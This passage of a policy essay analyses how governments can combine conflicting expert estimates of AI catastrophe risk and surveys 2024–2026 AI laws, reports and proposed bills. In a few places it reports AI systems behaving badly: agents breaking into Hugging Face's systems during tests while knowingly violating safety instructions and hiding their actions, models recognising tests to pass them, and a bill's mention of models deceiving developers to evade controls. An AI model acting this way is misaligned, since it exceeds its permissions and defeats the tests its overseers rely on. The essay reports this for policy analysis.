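Expert A has much less room to exaggerate, because nobody can report less than 0%. Averaging the odds is the only one of these decision rules that would let A secure "no new rules" by reporting a lower number, and 0.06% instead of 0.1% would be enough.

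Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". Even if everyone exaggerates, the distortions may not cancel out. Suppose each expert wants the average to be as close as possible to their own estimate. A and B will then report zero, C will report 60%, and the average will be 20%, which is C's true estimate.

Under the worst-case rule, Expert C doesn't need to exaggerate, since an estimate of 20% is already enough to trigger a moratorium. But an adviser who wants a moratorium for some other reason, such as a company that has fallen behind its competitors, could exploit the rule. That adviser might privately agree with Expert B, report 13%, and get the moratorium whatever anyone else says.

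A government that acts on the median estimate, 5%, will require safeguards. C cannot change this by exaggerating, because any report above 5% leaves the median where it is. But with the median, as with majority voting, a sincere warning from C has no more effect than a false one. If strong new evidence raised C's honest estimate to 90%, the government would still choose safeguards, even though by that estimate safeguards would lose 460 units and the moratorium would lose 150.

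The median also gives Expert B sole control of the decision, so any hidden interest B had would matter a great deal. It makes seats on the panel more valuable too, because two more experts who shared C's view would raise the median to 20%.

### What an interested adviser can credibly say

A government that knows an adviser's bias can't remove it just by subtracting it, because the adviser can exaggerate more to compensate. Suppose only the adviser knows the true probability, and the government considers every value from 0 to 20% equally likely. The adviser wants the government to act on a figure 2 percentage points above the truth. If the government subtracts 2 points from the adviser's estimate, the adviser will add 4 to the true figure, and the government will still act on a figure 2 points too high.

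*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth. In this example there can be at most two ranges, below 6% and above 6%, and the government acts on their midpoints, 3% and 13%. If the truth is exactly 6%, the adviser would like the government to act on 8%, which is equally far from both midpoints. The adviser therefore prefers 3% when the truth is below 6% and 13% when it is above, and has no reason to lie about the range. If the adviser wanted the government to act on a figure 5 or more points too high, no message would be believable. A precise number from an adviser with a known interest may therefore give the government no more information than "high" or "low" would.

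A second adviser may help, depending on what that adviser wants. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), studied a decision maker who consults two advisers in turn. In their model, hearing the second is always worthwhile if the two lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean the same way. With opposed advisers, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the whole truth. This is a good reason to hear from both people who would lose from a moratorium and people who would gain, and to let each side answer the other. However, both advisers in the model know the truth, whereas nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. Eight weeks of discussion between worried and sceptical participants in 2023 left most of their disagreement in place.

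The government could instead choose a rule that makes exaggeration pointless. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered people who each have a favourite point on a line and like other points less the further they are from it on either side. Each person reports only a favourite point. Moulin proved that a rule must choose the median of the reports, possibly with fixed ballots added (fewer than the number of people), if it treats everyone alike, never picks a point when everyone would prefer another, and gives nobody a reason to misreport.

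With three experts, the government can add two fixed ballots. If it sets one at 0% and the other at 100%, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If it sets both at 100%, the median of the five figures is the highest of the three reports. In this example, the highest report leads to the same policy as the worst-case rule, which is why C doesn't need to exaggerate under that rule. A cautious government can therefore set high fixed ballots without rewarding exaggeration.

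However, these rules reveal only the figure each expert wants the government to act on. A, B and C each want it to act on their own estimate. The company wants its competitors stopped, so any figure above 12.5% suits it, and no choice of fixed ballots will reveal what it believes.

### Do people exaggerate when it pays?

In laboratory experiments, people shade their votes to sway the result. *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) reports an experiment in which 135 students, in groups of five, voted on a number from 1 to 100. Each student had a target and earned more the closer the group's number came to it. Some groups used the average of the five votes, some dropped the highest and lowest votes before averaging, and some used the median. Under both kinds of average, most votes were at one end of the scale or the other. The result differed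 from what sincere votes would have produced by a mean of 8.5 points under the plain average, 9.4 under the trimmed average and 2.3 under the median.

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) asked 120 people, in groups of five, to divide a budget among three projects. About 6% of votes were sincere when the votes were averaged, and 19% when they were combined by a version of the median. People quickly learned to vote strategically under averaging. When they did not know what the others wanted, the sincere share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Many insincere votes under the median were harmless, because a sincere vote would not have improved the result. An earlier experiment on averaging, *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011), found milder distortion, with results between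 the sincere and the fully strategic outcome.

These participants earned money only from the result and had no reputation to protect. Professional judges do have reputations to protect, and they seem to respond to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, examined 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, an Olympic sport in which judges mark skiers' tricks out of 100. The organisers averaged all the scores until the 2018–19 season, when they began dropping the highest and lowest. Before the change, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.43 points more than the other judges did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards the differences were −0.10 and 0.21, and in the full analysis the favouritism was generally no longer statistically significant.

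The contrast with the laboratory is most likely due to embarrassment, since the published results show everyone which scores the organisers struck out. Panels grew from five judges to six or seven at the same time, and a year later the organisers added an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between scores. These changes may have contributed, although judges' scores for the same run did not become more alike after the alert was added.

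Economic forecasters sometimes have a reason to stand out instead. In a 1999 paper, David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum studied twenty years of American growth forecasts. They argued that a forecaster who alone predicts a surprising year wins valuable publicity, and found that how far forecasters strayed from the consensus varied by industry in a way consistent with this. This is weaker evidence than the halfpipe scores, because firms that want publicity may hire people who already hold unusual views.

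Estimates can be too high without anyone exaggerating. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points to selection, since people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They may report exactly what they believe. Others may be sincerely mistaken, perhaps because everyone around them agrees. The essay also suggests that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community, which would be a kind of exaggeration aimed at colleagues rather than governments.

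A government can correct for selection by inviting a broader panel, but this does nothing about exaggeration. Checking whether experts' judgments change when their incentives do can help distinguish exaggeration from sincere error. A judge who sincerely preferred the style of skiers from home would have kept giving them high scores after 2018. The evidence on AI risk is harder to interpret. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. They may have sincerely held those views about the distant future, or they may have exaggerated where nobody could check.

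### Paying experts to be accurate

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If C believes 20% and reports 20%, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.160. If C reports 33%, it rises to 0.177.

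This works if C cares only about the score. But reporting 33% also secures a moratorium that C thinks will save 30 units. If C cares about the country's losses as much as their own, the government would need a maximum penalty of almost 1,800 units to deter the lie, which is more than the loss from the catastrophe. The extra penalty is small because it depends on the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from changing the policy is the same however small a lie is needed.

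The government also can't score the forecast properly, because the experts are estimating what would happen without new rules, and nobody will find out if it imposes a moratorium. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a government could restore the incentive to forecast honestly by choosing its policy at random, giving every option at least a small chance, and adjusting the scores for those probabilities. Few governments would decide on a moratorium that way. And if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecast or receive a reward for it.

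The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to avoid this last problem by rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts. The method has done as well as ordinary scoring on some questions with known answers, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it relies on people having no better way to predict others' forecasts than to work out the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay on unreliable probabilities, point out that the tournament's published medians now offer an easier way. Future participants could start from those medians and change them only slightly.

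Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring can push estimates of rare disasters upward. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast r by −ln(r) if the event happens and by −ln(1 − r) if it does not. A forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should report the higher end.

A calculation doesn't support this. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%.

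| Report | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|
| 1% (the median) | 0.180 |
| 3.7% (the mean) | 0.158 |
| 10% (the higher end) | 0.187 |

Forecasters score best by reporting the mean, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote, and reporting the higher end scores worse than reporting the median. The mean is still almost four times the median here, so a reader who takes it for the forecaster's typical guess will be misled. But a government that wants to minimise expected loss needs the mean. The argument also doesn't apply to the tournament's forecasts for 2100, which the organisers did not score against outcomes.

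Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster overestimates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. On a mixture of common and rare events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart by logarithmic score. A check limited to rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, so if none did, that would suggest the estimates were too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for AI catastrophe, but mainly because there are no 300 similar events to check, rather than because of the scoring formula.

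Rewarding honesty is even harder when experts report a range. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule with a single-number score can make reporting true lower and upper probabilities strictly the best choice for every such expert. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that the decision maker must therefore tell forecasters its preferences. That may work with neutral forecasters, but it would also show Expert C how the government planned to use the top of the range, and so how far to raise it.

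### Protecting the decision

The median is the best protection when the government fears exaggeration more than it fears missing a sincere minority warning. Trimming protects less than it seems to, because an extreme report can change the average even after the government discards it. Suppose five experts report 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and the government averages the middle three to get 5%. If the fourth expert reports 20% instead of 7%, the government drops the 20% but includes the 9%, which raises the average to 5.7%.

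Asking experts for their reasons helps recover information that the median leaves out. If C reports 90%, the government can look at C's evidence and decide whether to depart from the median. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind every forecast. An expert who has inflated a number must then invent an argument for it, which other experts can attack. Asking for reasons favours people who argue well, and it won't expose an expert who gives sound reasons for worrying but a higher number than they support.

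The government can also collect the estimates before the experts know how those estimates will affect the decision. If C doesn't know that the moratorium becomes the best policy at 12.5%, C can't choose a report just large enough to secure it, though C will still know which way to shade the estimate. The experts can submit sealed estimates, which the government opens only after publishing its rule and its degree of caution, so it still follows the advice to publish both before it sees the scores. The experts should give their policy recommendations separately, so that C can argue for a moratorium without shading the probability.

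Experts who have to bet on their estimates can expect to lose money if they exaggerate. In *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, Nau (1999) gives each expert a limited stake and lets them say how much of it they would risk at different odds. The group's opinion is then the average of the experts' opinions, weighted by their stakes. If C believed the probability was 20% but risked €100 at the odds for 33%, C would expect to lose about €39.

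The limit on stakes protects experts from opponents who know more than they do, but it also limits what they can lose by lying. A company with billions at stake would willingly lose €39 to sway the decision. Nau adds that betting odds reflect how much people value money in each outcome as well as what they believe. This is a serious problem for bets on catastrophe, because the winner would collect when money might be worthless. Bets are more useful for nearer events, such as a serious but limited AI accident next year.

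Exaggeration sometimes leaves traces. An unbiased judge on a panel of five should give the highest score about a fifth of the time, but Krumer and colleagues found that before trimming, judges gave it to skiers from their own country significantly more often. A government consulting AI experts could look for estimates that cluster just above the figure at which the policy changes, or that rise soon after it announces its rule. It could also ask for the steps behind an estimate. If C gives a 50% chance that a dangerous system will be built and a 40% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, but reports 33% overall, the steps support only 20% unless C can name another way a catastrophe could happen. An expert may have a good explanation for any of these patterns, so the government should ask for one before it discounts the estimate.

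## What AI reports and laws have done about unresolved disagreement

The main official reports and laws on catastrophic AI risk contain no formula for ranking policies. Lawmakers have dealt with expert disagreement mostly by assigning the burden of proof, which determines who must produce evidence and who prevails if it is inconclusive. They rarely name a decision rule, so matching their choices to one requires interpretation.

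A rule that the economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 shows the effect of the burden of proof. The decision maker keeps the current policy unless some alternative is better under every probability in the set. In the three-expert example, a government with no new rules will keep that policy, because safeguards do worse on Expert A's figures. A government that already requires safeguards will keep them, and one that has already imposed a moratorium will keep it. The experts' estimates are the same in all three cases, so the policy depends only on the starting point.

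The same happens when a company wants to release a single AI model. Suppose the law allows at most a 2% chance of catastrophe, and A, B and C give their usual estimates for this model. If the company must convince all three experts that the risk is below 2%, B and C will block the release. If the government must convince all three that the risk is above 2%, A will let it go ahead.

### Reports that leave the disagreement open

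Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired both editions. The first, from January 2025, recorded three opinions about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. The report did not average these opinions or choose between them.

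Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma". In the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is the trade-off between the value of information and the harm waiting may cause. In the three-expert example, even a perfect study stopped being worth the wait once more than about 19% of the danger fell within the study period. Nobody has a credible figure of that kind for AI, so policymakers can't calculate whether waiting is worthwhile.

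Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. They separate risks with solid empirical evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks whose evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. For AI progress up to 2030, they use four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. Their approach is closest to keeping a set of probabilities without ranking the options. That is defensible, since more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to review the report, and a recommendation would have required them to agree on values as well as facts. But the report describes three camps on loss of control without indicating their size or reliability, which gives a minister little basis for weighting them.

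The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly appointed its 40 members. In its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the panel warned that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Its next publication was about an incident that summer in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests at OpenAI.

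In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel offered two readings of this event. The first is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and safeguards had not kept up with capabilities. The second, which the panel considered more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

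That refusal matters because people easily mistake a lack of proof of danger for proof of safety. The panel still did not settle where the burden of proof lies, since its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Like the international reports, its work most resembles a set of probabilities without a rule for choosing. But the panel was much firmer about safeguards than about the probability of disaster, and said that the traditional model of safeguarding was unravelling. Expert A could accept that statement and still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%.

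### California's veto and the laws that followed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Experts who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can still agree on how many operations its training used, and a developer can estimate that number before training starts. A compute threshold therefore lets a government decide whom to regulate without first settling the dispute about risk.

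The bill's main duty did depend on that dispute. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. A developer would have judged the risk first, and the state's attorney general could then have challenged that judgement in court. The bill didn't specify what probability would be unreasonable, or whose estimate would count.

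Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing, but agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. This approach is closest to gathering more information before choosing, with no new rules in the meantime. Newsom did not conclude that the sceptics were right, and he gave no probabilities.

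In June 2025, a group of experts convened by Newsom and led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They were unsure whether the people who feared the most extreme risks were right, but said that inaction would have extremely serious consequences if they were. They also rejected the idea that only past harm counts as evidence, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. Their proposals included public disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, but they did not argue for or against any particular bill.

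The experts compared the harm of inaction if the pessimists are right with the modest burden of disclosure if they are wrong. This resembles minimax regret only loosely, because the experts didn't compare the regrets of a full list of policies. A moratorium, for example, might also have avoided the regret of inaction.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after the veto, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical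 safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million.

SB 53 requires the state to show that a developer broke a reporting rule or its own framework, rather than requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. It gives the state no general power to stop a release. Of the decision rules, the law is closest to taking no-regret measures that also produce information. In the three-expert example, two years of accident records were worth 4.1 units to a government that could see them before it chose a policy, so a reporting duty that imposes little burden could be worthwhile even if it prevented no harm. But reporting helps only if smaller incidents come before a catastrophe and developers look for danger. A company that has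 never tested for a problem has less to disclose than one that has tested thoroughly. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to explain how they assess risks and by protecting employees who speak out.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both New York and California, legislators voted to limit risk, but after the governor intervened, the state required disclosure instead. Illinois legislators passed a frontier-model bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's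 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Newsom's objection to compute thresholds has become stronger since the veto. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and from using more computing power when models generate answers. SB 53 counts the operations used for later training, but not those used to generate answers. A model could therefore become more dangerous without getting closer to the threshold.

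### The European Union's presumption of risk

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. If a company trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Act explicitly puts the burden of proof on the company, so doubt counts against it.

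Companies with models above the threshold must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while companies with older models have until August 2027. The Act lets the Commission fine companies from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

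A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories set an acceptable level of risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about their tests and safeguards. They must also make a first report of any serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

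Unusually, the code explicitly recognises the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess. That principle does not by itself determine how cautious to be, as the Rio and Wingspread versions showed. The safety margin comes closer to a formula. It resembles the margin in info-gap theory, which measures how wrong a best guess can be before a plan becomes unacceptable, though this comparison is an interpretation.

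Under the code, a company sets its own limit, judges whether its model is within it and sends the Commission its reasons. It doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval before each release. A company that shares Expert A's view of the world could in good faith release a model that Expert C would have held back, and the Commission would then have to decide whether A's reasoning was good enough.

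### If-then commitments

AI companies have tried to avoid arguing about probabilities by making promises that depend on what their models can do. Karnofsky described such "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper. Under one, a company promises to delay any model that has a certain dangerous ability until certain safeguards are in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

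People with very different estimates can agree on such a promise, because sceptics expect the condition to be met late or never, and so expect to give up little by agreeing. The promise works like the adaptive plan in which the government imposed a moratorium only after repeated accidents. It becomes difficult to apply when nobody can tell whether the condition has been met.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent in July. Neither company had established that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but each added the safeguards because it could not rule this out. The condition in the commitment had in effect changed from "if the model has this ability" to "unless tests show that it lacks it", which put the burden of proof on the company that wanted to release the model.

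That resembles the statistical version of the worst-case rule, in which decision-makers prepare for the worst possibility that a test has not rejected. But the companies applied this approach only to their choice of safeguards. They still released the models, which the worst-case rule might not have supported if withholding them had been among the options.

Tests also provide weaker evidence of safety than they used to, because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model would pass a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that often recognises the test would pass 80% of the time. A pass would then lower Expert B's estimate only from 5% to 4.2%, and Expert C's from 20% to 17.4%. What happens after such a weak test depends on who has the burden of proof. The company must add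 safeguards if it has to rule out danger, but it can carry on if the government has to demonstrate danger.

If-then commitments also rely on companies to enforce their own rules. Each company writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results, and can change its policy. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

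### The White House accord

The US government's first steps in 2026 were also voluntary. An executive order of 2 June provided for voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced models, but the administration kept the review framework confidential. In September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked President Trump to publish it (ARI, 2026). As long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell what evidence reviewers ask for or what happens if reviewers disagree about it.

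On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
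3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

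People with opposed estimates can sign such a document because it does not commit them to any view of the danger. Like an adaptive plan, it leaves room for stricter rules later, but it sets no signpost or trigger for adopting them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration and the companies added deadlines for four of its goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that standards for controls and reviews by boards are due in January. An auditor could make it harder for a company to ignore a failed control, but the accord does not require a company to convince any outsider before releasing a model.

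### Disclosure or approval

By 4 December 2026, Congress had considered three serious proposals for binding AI rules, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what must happen before a model is released.

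The FRONTIER Act relies most on disclosure. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced its first version, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like SB 53, that version set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above the threshold would have to publish reports on their models and report incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

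The July bill's list of critical safety incidents shows what evidence its sponsors wanted (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The list includes stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a designed test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Such deception could change the views of both B and A, but the developer would first have to notice it and recognise what it meant.

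Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. A developer would have to disclose its risks, and the government would have to find a reason before stepping in. This is close to gathering information while keeping the power to intervene in an emergency.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would reverse that default. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify its safety. If the evidence was inconclusive, the model would stay unreleased. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice, so the voluntary reviews may already work more like an approval process.

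The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy put the burden of proof on developers, saying they should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

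The draft would let a federal centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, which is closer to the moratorium in the example than anything in the other two proposals. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Unlike approval, liability leaves the decision to the developer and makes the developer pay for a bad one. A developer that agreed with Expert A would still expect to pay very little. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately.

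Approval and disclosure lead to different mistakes when experts cannot agree. A regulator that must approve every model will sometimes delay a harmless one, depriving the public of its benefits. Under disclosure, a dangerous model is more likely to reach the public before anyone has proved the danger. Approval also gives developers a stronger reason to look for evidence, since they cannot release anything without it. Under either system, an official who has to judge whether a model is too dangerous still needs a rule for choosing between A's estimate and C's, or for combining them.

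A narrower bill avoids much of this choice. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would preserve a later government's options, which is useful whichever expert turns out to be right, as long as the switch works and someone is willing to use it.

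DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a June draft of federal legislation, the forerunner of FRONTIER, could override three state laws on frontier developers. But Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

In the table, the precautionary principle is the only entry in the last column that comes from the text itself. The others are interpretations.

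| Document | Trigger | Burden of proof | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Reports, 2025 and 2026 | None | Not assigned | Set of probabilities, with no ranking |
| UN panel's report and brief, 2026 | None | Not assigned, but doubt is no proof of safety | Set of probabilities, with a warning about waiting |
| California expert report, 2025 | None fixed | Developers should disclose and allow outside checks | Minimax regret, loosely |
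| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developer before release, attorney general in court | A limit on acceptable risk |
| Veto of SB 1047 | None | Supporters of new rules | Learn before acting |
| SB 53, in force, and RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | State must show a breach of the rules | No-regret measures that buy information |
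| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | 10²⁵ operations | Developer | Precautionary principle, with a safety margin |
| If-then commitments, voluntary | A dangerous ability, or failure to rule one out | Developer, which is also the judge | Adaptive plan, with the worst-case rule for unclear tests |
| White House accord, voluntary | Training or deploying a frontier model | Nobody outside the company has to be convinced | None, though it leaves room to adapt |
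| FRONTIER Act, proposed | 10²⁶ operations in the July version | Government, if it wants to block a model | Buy information and keep an emergency brake |
| MONITOR Act, proposed | Release of an advanced model | Developer | Worst-case rule, if approval requires ruling out serious danger |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Internal or external use of a frontier model | Developer | A limit on acceptable risk, with possible limits on the pace of progress |

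## The dispute over which rule AI policy should follow

Existing AI laws leave much of the choice between experts to whoever has the burden of proof. Researchers have argued about who should bear that burden, and about whether governments should use estimates like those of A, B and C at all.

### The case against acting on the probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of existential risk to justify restricting AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases or to a well-tested theory. Astronomers use both to estimate the risk from asteroids. They work out how often large impacts occur from records of thousands of small ones, and they use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*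 argues that AI has no comparable past cases and no theory from which anyone could calculate the risk. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a justification for limiting people's freedom. They therefore put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions.

They set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They do not expect people who hold this view and people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to persuade each other.

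They also think compromise will usually fail, because a measure that protects against one danger can worsen another. If only a few licensed companies could build powerful models, governments could watch them more easily. But those companies would gain power, and a flaw in one model could expose every product that relied on it. Letting anyone download powerful models would spread power more widely, but might release a system that nobody could control. They think cost-benefit analysis doesn't help, because nobody knows whether some policies would raise or lower the risk, let alone by how much.

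Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions prove wrong. They favour resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from later shocks, and they sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI proves hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
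| Building capacity | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | Still helps |
| Direct protection | Early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | Still helps |
| Spreading AI and its oversight | Open model releases, competition, several regulators instead of one | May make things worse |

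They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The fourth relies on their own worldview being right. They still recommend it, but cautiously, and want governments to be more prepared to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

### Are no-regret measures enough?

Suppose the first three groups together cost the government in the example 0.1 units, after counting their other benefits, and cut the probability of catastrophe by a fifth. The expected losses are then:

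| Policy | Expert A (0.1%) | Expert B (5%) | Expert C (20%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1 | 50 | 200 | 120 |
| Resilience measures only | **0.9** | 40.1 | 160.1 | 80.1 |
| Mandatory safeguards | 10.5 | **35** | 110 | **30** |
| Moratorium | 60.1 | 65 | **80** | 59.2 |

The government should adopt the resilience measures because they beat having no new rules whichever expert is right. But they are "no regret" only compared with doing nothing. If C were right, a government that adopted only these measures would have a regret of 80 units.

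Adding the resilience measures to one of the other policies works better. If each policy reduces the danger that remains after those measures, safeguards become worthwhile above 2.5% instead of 2%, and the moratorium above 15.6% instead of 12.5%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that resilience weakens the case for drastic intervention, although C's estimate is still above the new threshold for a moratorium.

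Their position is close to Bewley's decision rule, which here means keeping unrestricted development unless a change helps under every credible view. The fourth group breaks this rule, since open releases could be harmful if the pessimists are right. Being ready to change course also offers little protection against that harm, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

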